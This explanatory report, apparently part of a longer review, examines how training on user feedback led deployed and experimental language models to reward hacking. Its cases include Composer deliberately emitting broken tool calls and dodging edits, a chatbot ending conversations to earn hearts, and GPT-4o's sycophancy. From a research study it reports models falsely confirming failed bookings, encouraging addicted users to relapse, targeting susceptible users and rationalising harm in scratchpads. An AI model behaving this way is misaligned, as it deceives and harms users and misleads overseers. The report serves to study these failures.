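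Calculating a separate penalty λ for every prompt would take too much compute, so the proposed method uses a single value that keeps average agreement constant. Agreement still rises on some prompts. If two prompts both start at 30% agreement and agreeing has reward advantages of 0.9 and 0.1, a shared penalty of about 0.53 takes the first to 38% and the second to 22%.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), which subtracted a similar signal and found less sycophancy under best-of-*N*. The formula needs a detector that recognises agreement, but agreement is hard to recognise when an answer endorses a claim through emphasis or by leaving out an objection. The model may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The developer also has to know when the user is wrong, or the penalty will discourage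 agreement with users who are right.

Meta's grader gives an idea of how reliable current detectors are. On 299 answers labelled by three of the researchers, it flagged all 131 that the majority considered inappropriate agreement, but also 24 of the 168 that the majority considered acceptable. When different language models were used as the grader on the human preference data, they gave the same verdict on only 71 to 78% of answers. A penalty based on such verdicts would apply to much of the sycophancy, but also to some answers that agreed with users who were right.

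## What production models learned from live user signals

Cursor, Meta and OpenAI have each described how one of their products learned something unwanted from users' reactions. Only OpenAI's case is mainly about flattery. Cursor's coding model learned to avoid work it might fail at, and Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often.

### Composer's broken tool calls and clarifying questions

A coding agent does much of its work by writing commands, known as tool calls, that open files or run programs. The software can't carry out a call if the format is wrong, and Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained such invalid calls. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor's model Composer then learned to emit a broken call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward.

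An example with invented numbers shows why discarding examples had this effect. Suppose a finished task earns 1 and a failed one earns −1. If Composer succeeds at some kind of task 20% of the time, a real attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Discarding a broken call has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, because neither contributes to the weight update. Training therefore makes real attempts at such tasks less likely and broken calls more likely. With these numbers, this happens whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, any attempt with some chance of success has a higher expected reward.

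Learning from live use probably made this shortcut more attractive than it would have been in simulation. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, an infrastructure company, explains that a model in simulated training can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times. The training system then scores each attempt relative to the others, so the model is penalized little for failing a task that almost every attempt fails. A real user's request gets only one attempt. Unless the system corrects for difficulty in some other way, a hard task brings a low reward even when the model does as well as it can, so the model can get a higher reward by avoiding hard tasks.

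Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, but a reply without an edit could not. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage questions when the request was clear. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. Staff noticed the fall through their monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share.

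Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, also gets a neutral reward for doing nothing. That is reasonable for a product that interrupts people, since the programmer can keep typing when Tab makes no suggestion. But a neutral reward for inaction is dangerous when people have asked a product to do something, because someone who asks an agent to fix a bug gets nothing if the agent does not act.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

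Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any stage between the user's reaction and the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark exposes it. Real users need working code and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack effectively alerts developers to a problem.

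Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, gives another reason to prefer live training. He told Sequoia Capital that models can sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment, and then try to raise their reward with tricks they don't use in production. Training on production data leaves no difference between training and deployment for them to detect.

Cursor's incidents support the argument less well. The company found the drop in edits through its monitoring, and it doesn't credit user complaints with either discovery. Users who ran into broken tool calls may well have complained, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the complaints could not lower the reward. A single clarifying question looks considerate, and no individual user could tell that Composer was asking everyone more questions than it had the week before.

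Simulated training also has defences missing from the argument. In one kind of simulated task for Composer 2.5, the training system deleted a feature from a program and the model had to write it again. The model once reverse-engineered a leftover cache file to recover the deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught both workarounds with monitoring software that uses AI agents. A user would have been a poor judge of either, since the resulting code might have worked perfectly.

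Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. This is true by definition, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want. The feedback also comes only from the users who remain. Cassano points out that a model has to be good before live training can start, because people who dislike it won't use it or give feedback. A fault that drives people away therefore reduces the feedback that could reveal it.

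Cursor's claim holds for failures that users notice and object to, as long as they keep using the product and their objections affect the reward. A programmer will usually notice when code doesn't run, but may accept code that works today and will be hard to maintain, or a confident but wrong explanation of a bug.

### Hearts and farewells at Meta

Meta measured the side effects of using the heart emoji, which it calls a Love reaction, as a user signal at several strengths. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts had the strongest link with retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant. In a regression that controlled for factors such as the number of prompts a user wrote on the first day, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts that day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. A similar increase in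 thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and one in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

These correlations don't show that hearts cause retention. Someone who enjoys chatting with a machine may both send more hearts and come back more often, whatever the quality of the answers. At most, Meta's experiment raised the share of messages with hearts from about 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts did cause retention, and the 10-point figure refers to a share of all messages, that increase would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%. Meta did not report whether retention changed.

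Given one message with a heart and one without, the classifier that predicted hearts scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also checked it against ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of which Meta had trained directly to earn hearts. Its average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. However, the classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so they expected it to improve only tone and style.

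They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
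| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts increased at both weights, but the estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 1% to 19% for the lower weight and 19% to 37% for the higher one. The classifier's score rose by 18% and 33%, within the respective intervals, so it still predicted users' reactions fairly well after the model had been trained to raise that score. However, those reactions became less closely connected to good answers.

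The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, so the usual formula can roughly convert the decline into preference rates. A gap of 0.07 corresponds to annotators preferring the original version in about 52% of comparisons, and a gap of 0.25 to about 56%. Safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights. The classifier's low scores for justified refusals would tend to increase violations, and the separate safety reward apparently kept the increase from growing with the weight. Han and colleagues give no margins of error for the safety figures, so a difference of 1.4 points may be partly noise.

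The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while the length of their answers barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The models also began to end conversations. In the training data, people often gave a heart as a friendly way to finish, and a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The classifier learned to associate farewells with hearts, so the language model learned to produce them. In one example, a user says hello and the model replies that it was nice chatting. In another, a user repeatedly types gibberish and the most strongly trained version says goodbye each time.

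Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the version with weight 0.3, because only that version repeated its goodbyes. But at weight 0.1 the model already said "bye" almost three times as often as the original, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Asking fewer may be an improvement, since many people find "How can I help you further?" tiresome, but nobody at Meta had decided on it. The change resulted from when users gave hearts.

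Meta's researchers found the problem by reading responses and counting phrases, a method they warn doesn't scale. Hearts could not have revealed it, because a user annoyed by a premature goodbye leaves no heart. The researchers judged a weight of 0.1 the better balance and treated these "friendliness hacks" as a limit on how far to optimise for hearts. For later work, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer already has a high helpfulness score. This should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation and block one in reply to a greeting. They did not test the rule or measure whether any of the three versions agreed more often with users who were wrong.

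### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI's main account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was a batch update, so the weights did not change while people were talking to the model. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each one, it tested many small changes to the training process separately, combined those that looked useful, and evaluated the resulting model before release.

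The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Among other changes, it also used fresher training data and altered how the model used memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

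Changes that are harmless one at a time can easily make a model more sycophantic when combined. Suppose that the original rewards give 0.3 points more for correcting a mistaken user than for agreeing, and that two changes each add 0.2 points for agreeing. With either change alone, correcting still earns 0.1 points more, so training makes the model slightly less sycophantic. With both, agreeing earns 0.1 points more, so training makes the model more sycophantic. Only a test of the combined model would reveal the problem. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has published no comparable ones.

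OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but no evaluation that could block a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A small group of users also tried the update in an A/B test and seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, and the update had added a reward based on those ratings, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers had become more useful.

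Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. OpenAI's engineers had narrowed many candidate versions down to the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

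The accounts differ on how clear the internal warning was. OpenAI wrote that its expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some were concerned about the change in tone and style and some felt the behaviour was slightly off. Employees told The New York Times that the Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, found the model, HH, too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three of them said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts agree that the company had favourable numbers but also heard doubts from experienced testers, and that it released the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

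The public reacted immediately. Fortune described a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, and GPT-4o called this "incredibly powerful". Another user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and GPT-4o said it had potential. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

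Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams then examined what went into HH and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. This diagnosis is more definite than the company's public one but compatible with it. The case is strong evidence that user feedback contributed to the flattery and that checks based on user preference failed to catch it. Neither account mentions OpenAI retraining the same update without the thumbs reward, so the case doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from that reward.

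The rollback did not end the problem, because the earlier version it restored, a late March model that staff called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic. According to The New York Times, the company chose GG anyway because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

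OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Whether this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. People return to products that flatter them as well as to products that help them. If the company counts how often people return, HH would have passed, because people returned to it more often. Meta's researchers used retention in a similar way when they chose hearts as their signal.

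### OpenAI's later use of user signals

Later reporting suggests that GPT-4o had learned from its users long before the thumbs reward. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reprinted a Wall Street Journal article based partly on interviews with people who had worked on the model. OpenAI showed ChatGPT users pairs of answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. It trained GPT-4o on these choices, using a method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

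Early versions trained heavily in this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where visitors also choose between two answers. The number of daily ChatGPT users also rose, an increase one person called a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. The high LM Arena score was weak evidence that the model had become more useful overall, because the site measures nearly the same thing as the training data.

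OpenAI says it adjusted its training after April so that user feedback could not have too much influence. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less effusive, and many users complained that it was cold. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end.

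In December 2025 Altman asked staff to pause side projects and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He gave the top of the LM Arena leaderboard as an example of where the company should be. According to the Journal, he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer without becoming too agreeable. These statements show that OpenAI meant to keep learning from user reactions, but outsiders can't tell from them how much weight the reactions now carry or whether the balance is right.

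OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in stages. Individual subscribers lost access on 13 February 2026. OpenAI gave 3 April as the last date for business and education customers, who could still use the model inside custom versions of ChatGPT. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, OpenAI said publicly that few people still used the model. People briefed on the decision said that officials also told internal meetings they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain.

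### Which failures users reported

Users exposed HH's sycophancy within two days, although users in the A/B test had liked the model. This is probably because people in the test mostly saw answers to their own questions, and praise for one's own idea is easy to believe. Many of those who complained were looking at other people's screenshots, or had baited the model with an absurd claim to see whether it would agree. They already knew what a sensible answer would be. OpenAI also says its A/B tests couldn't measure sycophancy in enough detail, so some test users may have disliked the flattery without this showing up in the results.

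GG flattered people less conspicuously and remained the default for months. Some of the people it may have harmed most were delighted with it. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders began receiving emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. The company took these emails as a first warning, but if the same people had rated the model, their ratings would have counted in its favour.

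Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases span much more than the few days HH was in use, so they provide little evidence about that update in particular. OpenAI and some others also consider it unresolved how far chatbots cause such crises and how far these people would have become ill anyway. But a person who believes ChatGPT is revealing secrets to them has no reason to click thumbs-down, and several of these people kept returning to it for many hours a day.

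When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o, more than 20,000 people signed petitions, including some against the decision. One man credited the model with talking him out of suicide and helping him repair his relationship with his parents. Such reports deserve weight, and a developer would also misread its feedback if it assumed that every user who was fond of the model had been taken in by flattery. Ratings can't distinguish users the model has helped from users it has misled, because both may be grateful.

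Developers found the less conspicuous failures by counting or reading something other than the reward. Cursor tracked how often Composer edited code, Meta's researchers counted farewells and follow-up questions, and OpenAI's testers talked to the model at length. To choose what to count, developers have to guess what might go wrong, and farewells are much easier to count than unjustified compliments. Reading can catch problems nobody thought to count, but OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with HH and the company still released it because users liked it.

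## Deception and targeting of susceptible users in simulated training

Cursor, Meta and OpenAI mostly reported averages over all their users, which can't show whether a model treats some people worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined this by training small language models on the ratings of simulated users. The models learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage users with addictions to relapse. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and behave well with the rest. This early experiment used models that are weak by current standards, and no one appears to have repeated it with a stronger model or with real users.

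### The training loop

The main experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training. Each round had four steps.

1. The current model talks to simulated users, each in a different situation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 130,000 of these situations in advance.
2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
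3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers discard the rest.
4. KTO, the method for learning from single ratings, updates the weights, and the new checkpoint starts the next round.

In three of the four settings, a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct also supplied the ratings. The researchers trained until the average rating stopped rising, then examined the checkpoint with the highest rating, since a developer would probably pick that one.

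Keeping only the extremes makes this loop very sensitive to rare behaviour. As an invented example, suppose 4% of 1,600 replies hide a problem from the user, and each of these is rated higher than any honest reply. All 64 are then among the 100 replies in the top sixteenth, so a behaviour found in 4% of replies makes up 64% of the thumbs-up. A model that starts out almost always honest is therefore much less protected here than it would be against a weakly biased reward.

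| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Tempted by gambling, drugs, theft or the like | Support for giving in | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To hide the failure |
| Advice on actions | Unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or skipping medication | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
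| Political questions | Holds liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right views | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The original model behaved almost entirely well, although some of its advice on actions was harmful and it tended fairly strongly to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work and replacing it after a win. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

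Google's 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter Gemma-2 models also became more harmful. A Llama model trained only to imitate the best-rated conversations did too, though more slowly and less reliably. The problem therefore comes mainly from the ratings rather than from KTO.

### A booking that failed

In one of the booking situations, a user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* as an anniversary surprise for their parents. The assistant sends a query to the ticket database, which returns an error. The user sees only the assistant's next message, not the query or the error.

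A message that reports the booking error gets a low rating because the rating model is instructed that the user doesn't like errors. A message that falsely confirms the booking gets a high rating because the user can't check it yet. The trained model often gave false confirmations. It also learned to ask for more details as if it had never tried to book, and to suggest that the booking might be a bad idea.

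All three replies are rewarded because the rating comes before the family arrives at the theatre. Hindsight feedback would probably have penalised the false confirmation, though not necessarily the advice against going.

The researchers made concealment unusually easy to learn by having the tool fail every time and noting in the assistant's instructions that users would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. But they also instructed the assistant to give only ticket details that came from a successful query. When a model invented a confirmation, training on ratings had overridden that explicit instruction.

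### When 2% of users reward harmful answers

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. This is plausible for bookings, where no user can see the error, but much less plausible for therapy, where many people would value being told to stop gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. In conversations about overspending, for example, the rating model represented susceptible users as wanting the chatbot to approve of the spending and other users as wanting advice against it.

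The therapy model was never given these rating instructions. Its input was a set of notes about the user, like those an assistant with stored memory might keep, followed by the user's message. The notes gave the user's age, job, history and character. They described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and portrayed the others as independent.

When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving other users appropriate advice. It treated susceptible users almost as badly as when they made up a much larger share of the population. In a related test, the researchers gave a model trained with 10% susceptible users two versions of a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. The versions differed only in his character traits. The model told the dependent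 version to take a small hit to get through the week, and helped the independent version look for other ways to stay alert.

Good feedback from most users doesn't cancel the feedback from the susceptible minority, because the two groups' prompts differ. Training can make a harmful answer more likely when the prompt contains one kind of notes and less likely when it contains another, which earns more reward than treating all users alike. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, a summary for an online forum, argues that the absolute number of susceptible users probably matters more than their share, just as a model can learn to talk about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris.

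Averages hide this pattern. If the model harms every susceptible user and no one else, its overall rate of harmful answers is 2%. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful answers. Otherwise, the reviewer would typically see one to three, which could pass for isolated mistakes. Satisfaction scores would be high among both susceptible users and everyone else, since each group gets the answers it prefers.

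#### How clear the cues have to be

The 2% result depends on the model being able to identify susceptible users. Suppose a harmful answer gains as much approval from a susceptible user as it loses with anyone else. It then raises expected approval only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. When 2% of users are susceptible, the odds before any cue are 1 to 49, so a cue has to be more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others. A note that someone treats the chatbot's words as absolute truth easily meets that standard in this simulation, because the researchers wrote such notes only for susceptible users. Cues about real people are usually weaker, but two independent cues would be enough together if each were more than seven times as common among susceptible users.

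Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, in a population where half the users were susceptible:

- When they removed the notes but the message still made the user's type fairly clear, the model learned harmful behaviour faster than before.
- When the messages were hard to tell apart, it struggled with a single exchange but had no trouble with two.
- When the opening messages were identical, so that only the later conversation could reveal the type, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.
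- When the groups differed only in whether the notes suggested a liking for red or for blue, it learned to target the users who liked red, again faster than with the original notes.

The colour test shows that targeting doesn't require any understanding of vulnerability, only a cue that predicts which users reward harmful answers. The original notes may have slowed the learning, since a safety-trained model tends to be more careful with someone described as gullible. However, when half the users are susceptible, a weak cue is enough for harmful answers to increase average reward, so these tests don't show that subtle cues would also work when only 2% are susceptible.

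### Safety data and filtering

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into every round, using two public collections of human judgements, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Harm fell slightly in some settings but stayed high in others, even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training set. This is possibly because the collections contain no notes about dependent users, so a model can learn from them without changing how it responds to such notes. The researchers did not test this explanation.

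The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They gave it a short instruction, a long list of principles, or a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted to fly to Bali but had mentioned being worried about monkeys at the temples. After the flight search failed, the model planned to suggest other dates or destinations with less risk of monkeys. Williams and colleagues consider this tactic harder to detect than the false confirmations. A traveller will eventually discover that a ticket doesn't exist, but may never learn why an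 assistant advised against a trip.

The filter failed for two reasons. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the subtle steering. For bookings, this happened even though its input included the failed query and an instruction to treat hiding errors from the user as deceptive. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model became harmful anyway. Among the remaining replies, those that were slightly more encouraging got higher ratings. The forum summary suggests that the model extrapolated from these small differences to replies that the judge would have rejected.

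If that explanation is right, deleting the worst examples can't make user ratings safe to train on as long as the remaining examples still favour the more harmful of two acceptable answers. Removing suspect examples also did little in the work on OLMo 3, which suggests the same.

### Why standard tests missed the harm

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on two measures of sycophancy from the 2023 study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. The first is whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one, and the second is whether it praises a text more when the user likes or wrote it. They also used RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often a model completes sentences with offensive text.

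Scores on these tests worsened slightly for the therapy and political models when all users were susceptible. They stayed the same for the booking model and for the therapy model with 2% susceptible users. The model that gave advice on actions became less sycophantic on the tests as its advice got worse. Adding safety data to the therapy training greatly improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, so a developer who relied on the tests would have thought the safety data had worked.

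A quiz question contains no notes about a dependent user and no failed booking, so it can't trigger behaviour that depends on them. The harmful behaviour did carry over to topics the researchers had held out of training, and the model trained to give advice on actions consistently lied about bookings, which its training had not included.

A reader of the forum summary asked whether running the tests with a user's notes in the prompt would expose the problem. One of the researchers replied that developers could probably do this regularly for every user's stored memory, and that it would catch some but not all of the harmful behaviour.

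### Reasoning that justifies the trained behaviour

The training used no written reasoning. The researchers later told the therapy model to plan its answers in a hidden scratchpad and to keep asking itself why it had each goal, to test whether reasoning would lead it to identify its advice as harmful. The model almost never identified the harm.

In the most extreme case, the notes described a man who had never taken methamphetamine and was hesitant about drugs. According to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain he would die painfully if he took it. When he asked whether he should, the model recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. In one attempt, it wrote in its scratchpad that the doctors were wrong and it was right. In another, it misread the notes as predicting his death if he did not take the drug.

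Most scratchpads presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and few openly discussed exploiting the user's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. They relied on reading examples produced with an unusually insistent prompt, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, later found similar rationalising in a model of the same size that reasoned during training. Its reasoning increasingly misled a small monitor model.

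### How realistic the experiment is

Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' preference for harmful answers into the rating instructions, so the experiment shows what training does with such feedback but doesn't estimate how common it is. The advice setting is the least realistic, because a user who took the risk always had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly. The researchers acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to measure how often it does.

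Simulated users can distort results in other ways. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents that learned to exploit the quirks of a very predictable user simulator, so their reward rose while their real ability declined. A more varied simulator reduced the problem. Such quirks probably don't explain the main findings here, since the models learned exactly what the rating instructions favoured, but they could have affected how fast or how far the behaviour developed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found manipulative language more often in simulated dialogues than in those with real participants, probably because simulated users interact differently with the model.

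Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion doesn't require most users to be like the simulated ones, because a model can learn through training to identify and target even a small minority who reward harmful answers. They expect such a minority because some people want validation, some judge an answer before its bad effects appear, and a few may deliberately reward harmful behaviour. This is a strong reply to the objection that most users are sensible, but a weaker one to the objection that real cues are less clear than the notes in the experiment.

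They also cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people can be misled in similar ways. Chandna and colleagues later found faults in that study's training setup, which make it weaker evidence.

### Evidence from real users and newer models

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on whether such a minority exists in *Who's in Charge?*. They ran automated classifiers on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. That is a sixth of the 2% in the simulation, but a service with a million conversations a day would have more than 3,000 such conversations daily. Not all of the users in them would reward harmful answers.

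They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could have distorted their beliefs, or in which Claude made moral judgements or personal decisions for them. The share of thumbs-up was also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways they often regretted.

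This supports the assumption behind the simulation, with some reservations. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. A reward model also doesn't necessarily learn the bias. When Sharma and colleagues used a standard Anthropic reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the share of answers of this kind hardly changed.

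*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest extension of the training experiment. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a slightly newer model of the same size, on therapy conversations with simulated users, varying the share who had biased views. A separate test then measured how often the model was deceptive. After KTO training, the rate was 27.9% with no biased users, 31.1% with 10%, 30.2% with 20% and 32.2% when all users were biased. Since the rate was lower at 20% than at 10%, differences of about a point probably mean little. The study measured general dishonesty and did not check whether the model singled out the biased users. Hu and colleagues left a study with real people to future work, partly because truly biased users are hard to recruit.

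*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026) cited only the studies by Williams, Wen and Hu and their colleagues as evidence that feedback, bad examples or biased users can make models manipulative or dishonest.

Newer models can use what people reveal about themselves. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers toward an option that the model would not otherwise recommend. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but when given the instruction, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money trouble in this way.

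In this experiment, the behaviour came from an instruction, not from training on feedback. The results show that the ability to exploit a weakness is common, but how often models use it varies widely. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most recent OpenAI model tested, pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, even when the instruction promised points for success. No one has published a test of whether repeated rewards from users would change that.

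## Whether sycophancy builds up over repeated updates

The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments kept the same preferences throughout training. But a deployed model may go through hundreds of updates, and its users may react differently after months of use. Sycophancy can accumulate if each update makes the model slightly more agreeable. It can also grow because agreeable answers change the users or the data they produce. Accumulation depends heavily on how the developer applies the KL penalty.

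### Thirty rounds with the same small bias

In the exact one-round solution that Shapira and colleagues use, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β·*r*) and then rescales. Suppose that every agreeing answer earns *g* more reward than every correcting one, and let *p_t* be the share of agreeing answers after *t* rounds. Dividing the agreeing share by the correcting share cancels the rescaling:

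*p_(t+1)* / (1 − *p_(t+1)*) = e^(β·*g*) · *p_t* / (1 − *p_t*)

The logarithm of these odds therefore rises by β·*g*, the strength of optimisation times the reward gap. If each checkpoint becomes the reference model for the next round, the increases add up:

log-odds after *T* rounds = log-odds at the start + *T* · β · *g*

If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, every round has the same solution, so agreement does not rise after the first round. The table shows both cases for a model that starts at 30% agreement, with β·*g* at 0.1.

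| Rounds | Each checkpoint becomes the next reference | Original model stays the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 10 | 54% | 32% |
| 20 | 76% | 32% |
| 30 | 90% | 32% |

This idealised calculation assumes exact optimisation and a gap that never changes, and both starting numbers are invented. But a value of 0.1 requires little bias. With β at 1, it corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer in 52.5% of comparisons. At the five-hour intervals that Cursor reported for Composer, 30 rounds would take just over six days.

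One moderately biased round has little effect on a model that nearly always corrects mistakes, but the effect accumulates over repeated rounds. With the same bias each round, a model that starts by agreeing with 1% of mistakes agrees with 17% after 30 rounds and more than half after the 46th.

A moving reference also makes the KL penalty much less effective. In the 30% example, the divergence between consecutive checkpoints never exceeds about 0.001, but the divergence between the last checkpoint and the original model is 0.78. A developer could split the penalty between the previous checkpoint and the original model. If the original model's share is κ, the log-odds settle at β·*g*/κ above their starting value. Agreement would then level off at 54% with κ at one tenth and at 34% with κ at one half.

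When rewards vary within each group of answers, repeated updates can reverse an early rise or fall in agreement. *T* rounds at strength β have the same result as one round at strength *T*·β, so the highest-scoring answers matter more with every round. In the earlier example where a few corrections scored far above everything else, agreement rises in the first round at β = 0.5 and falls in every later round. If a few flattering answers score highest, agreement can fall at first and rise later. The first few updates therefore don't reliably predict the result of a long series.

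### Where the process settles

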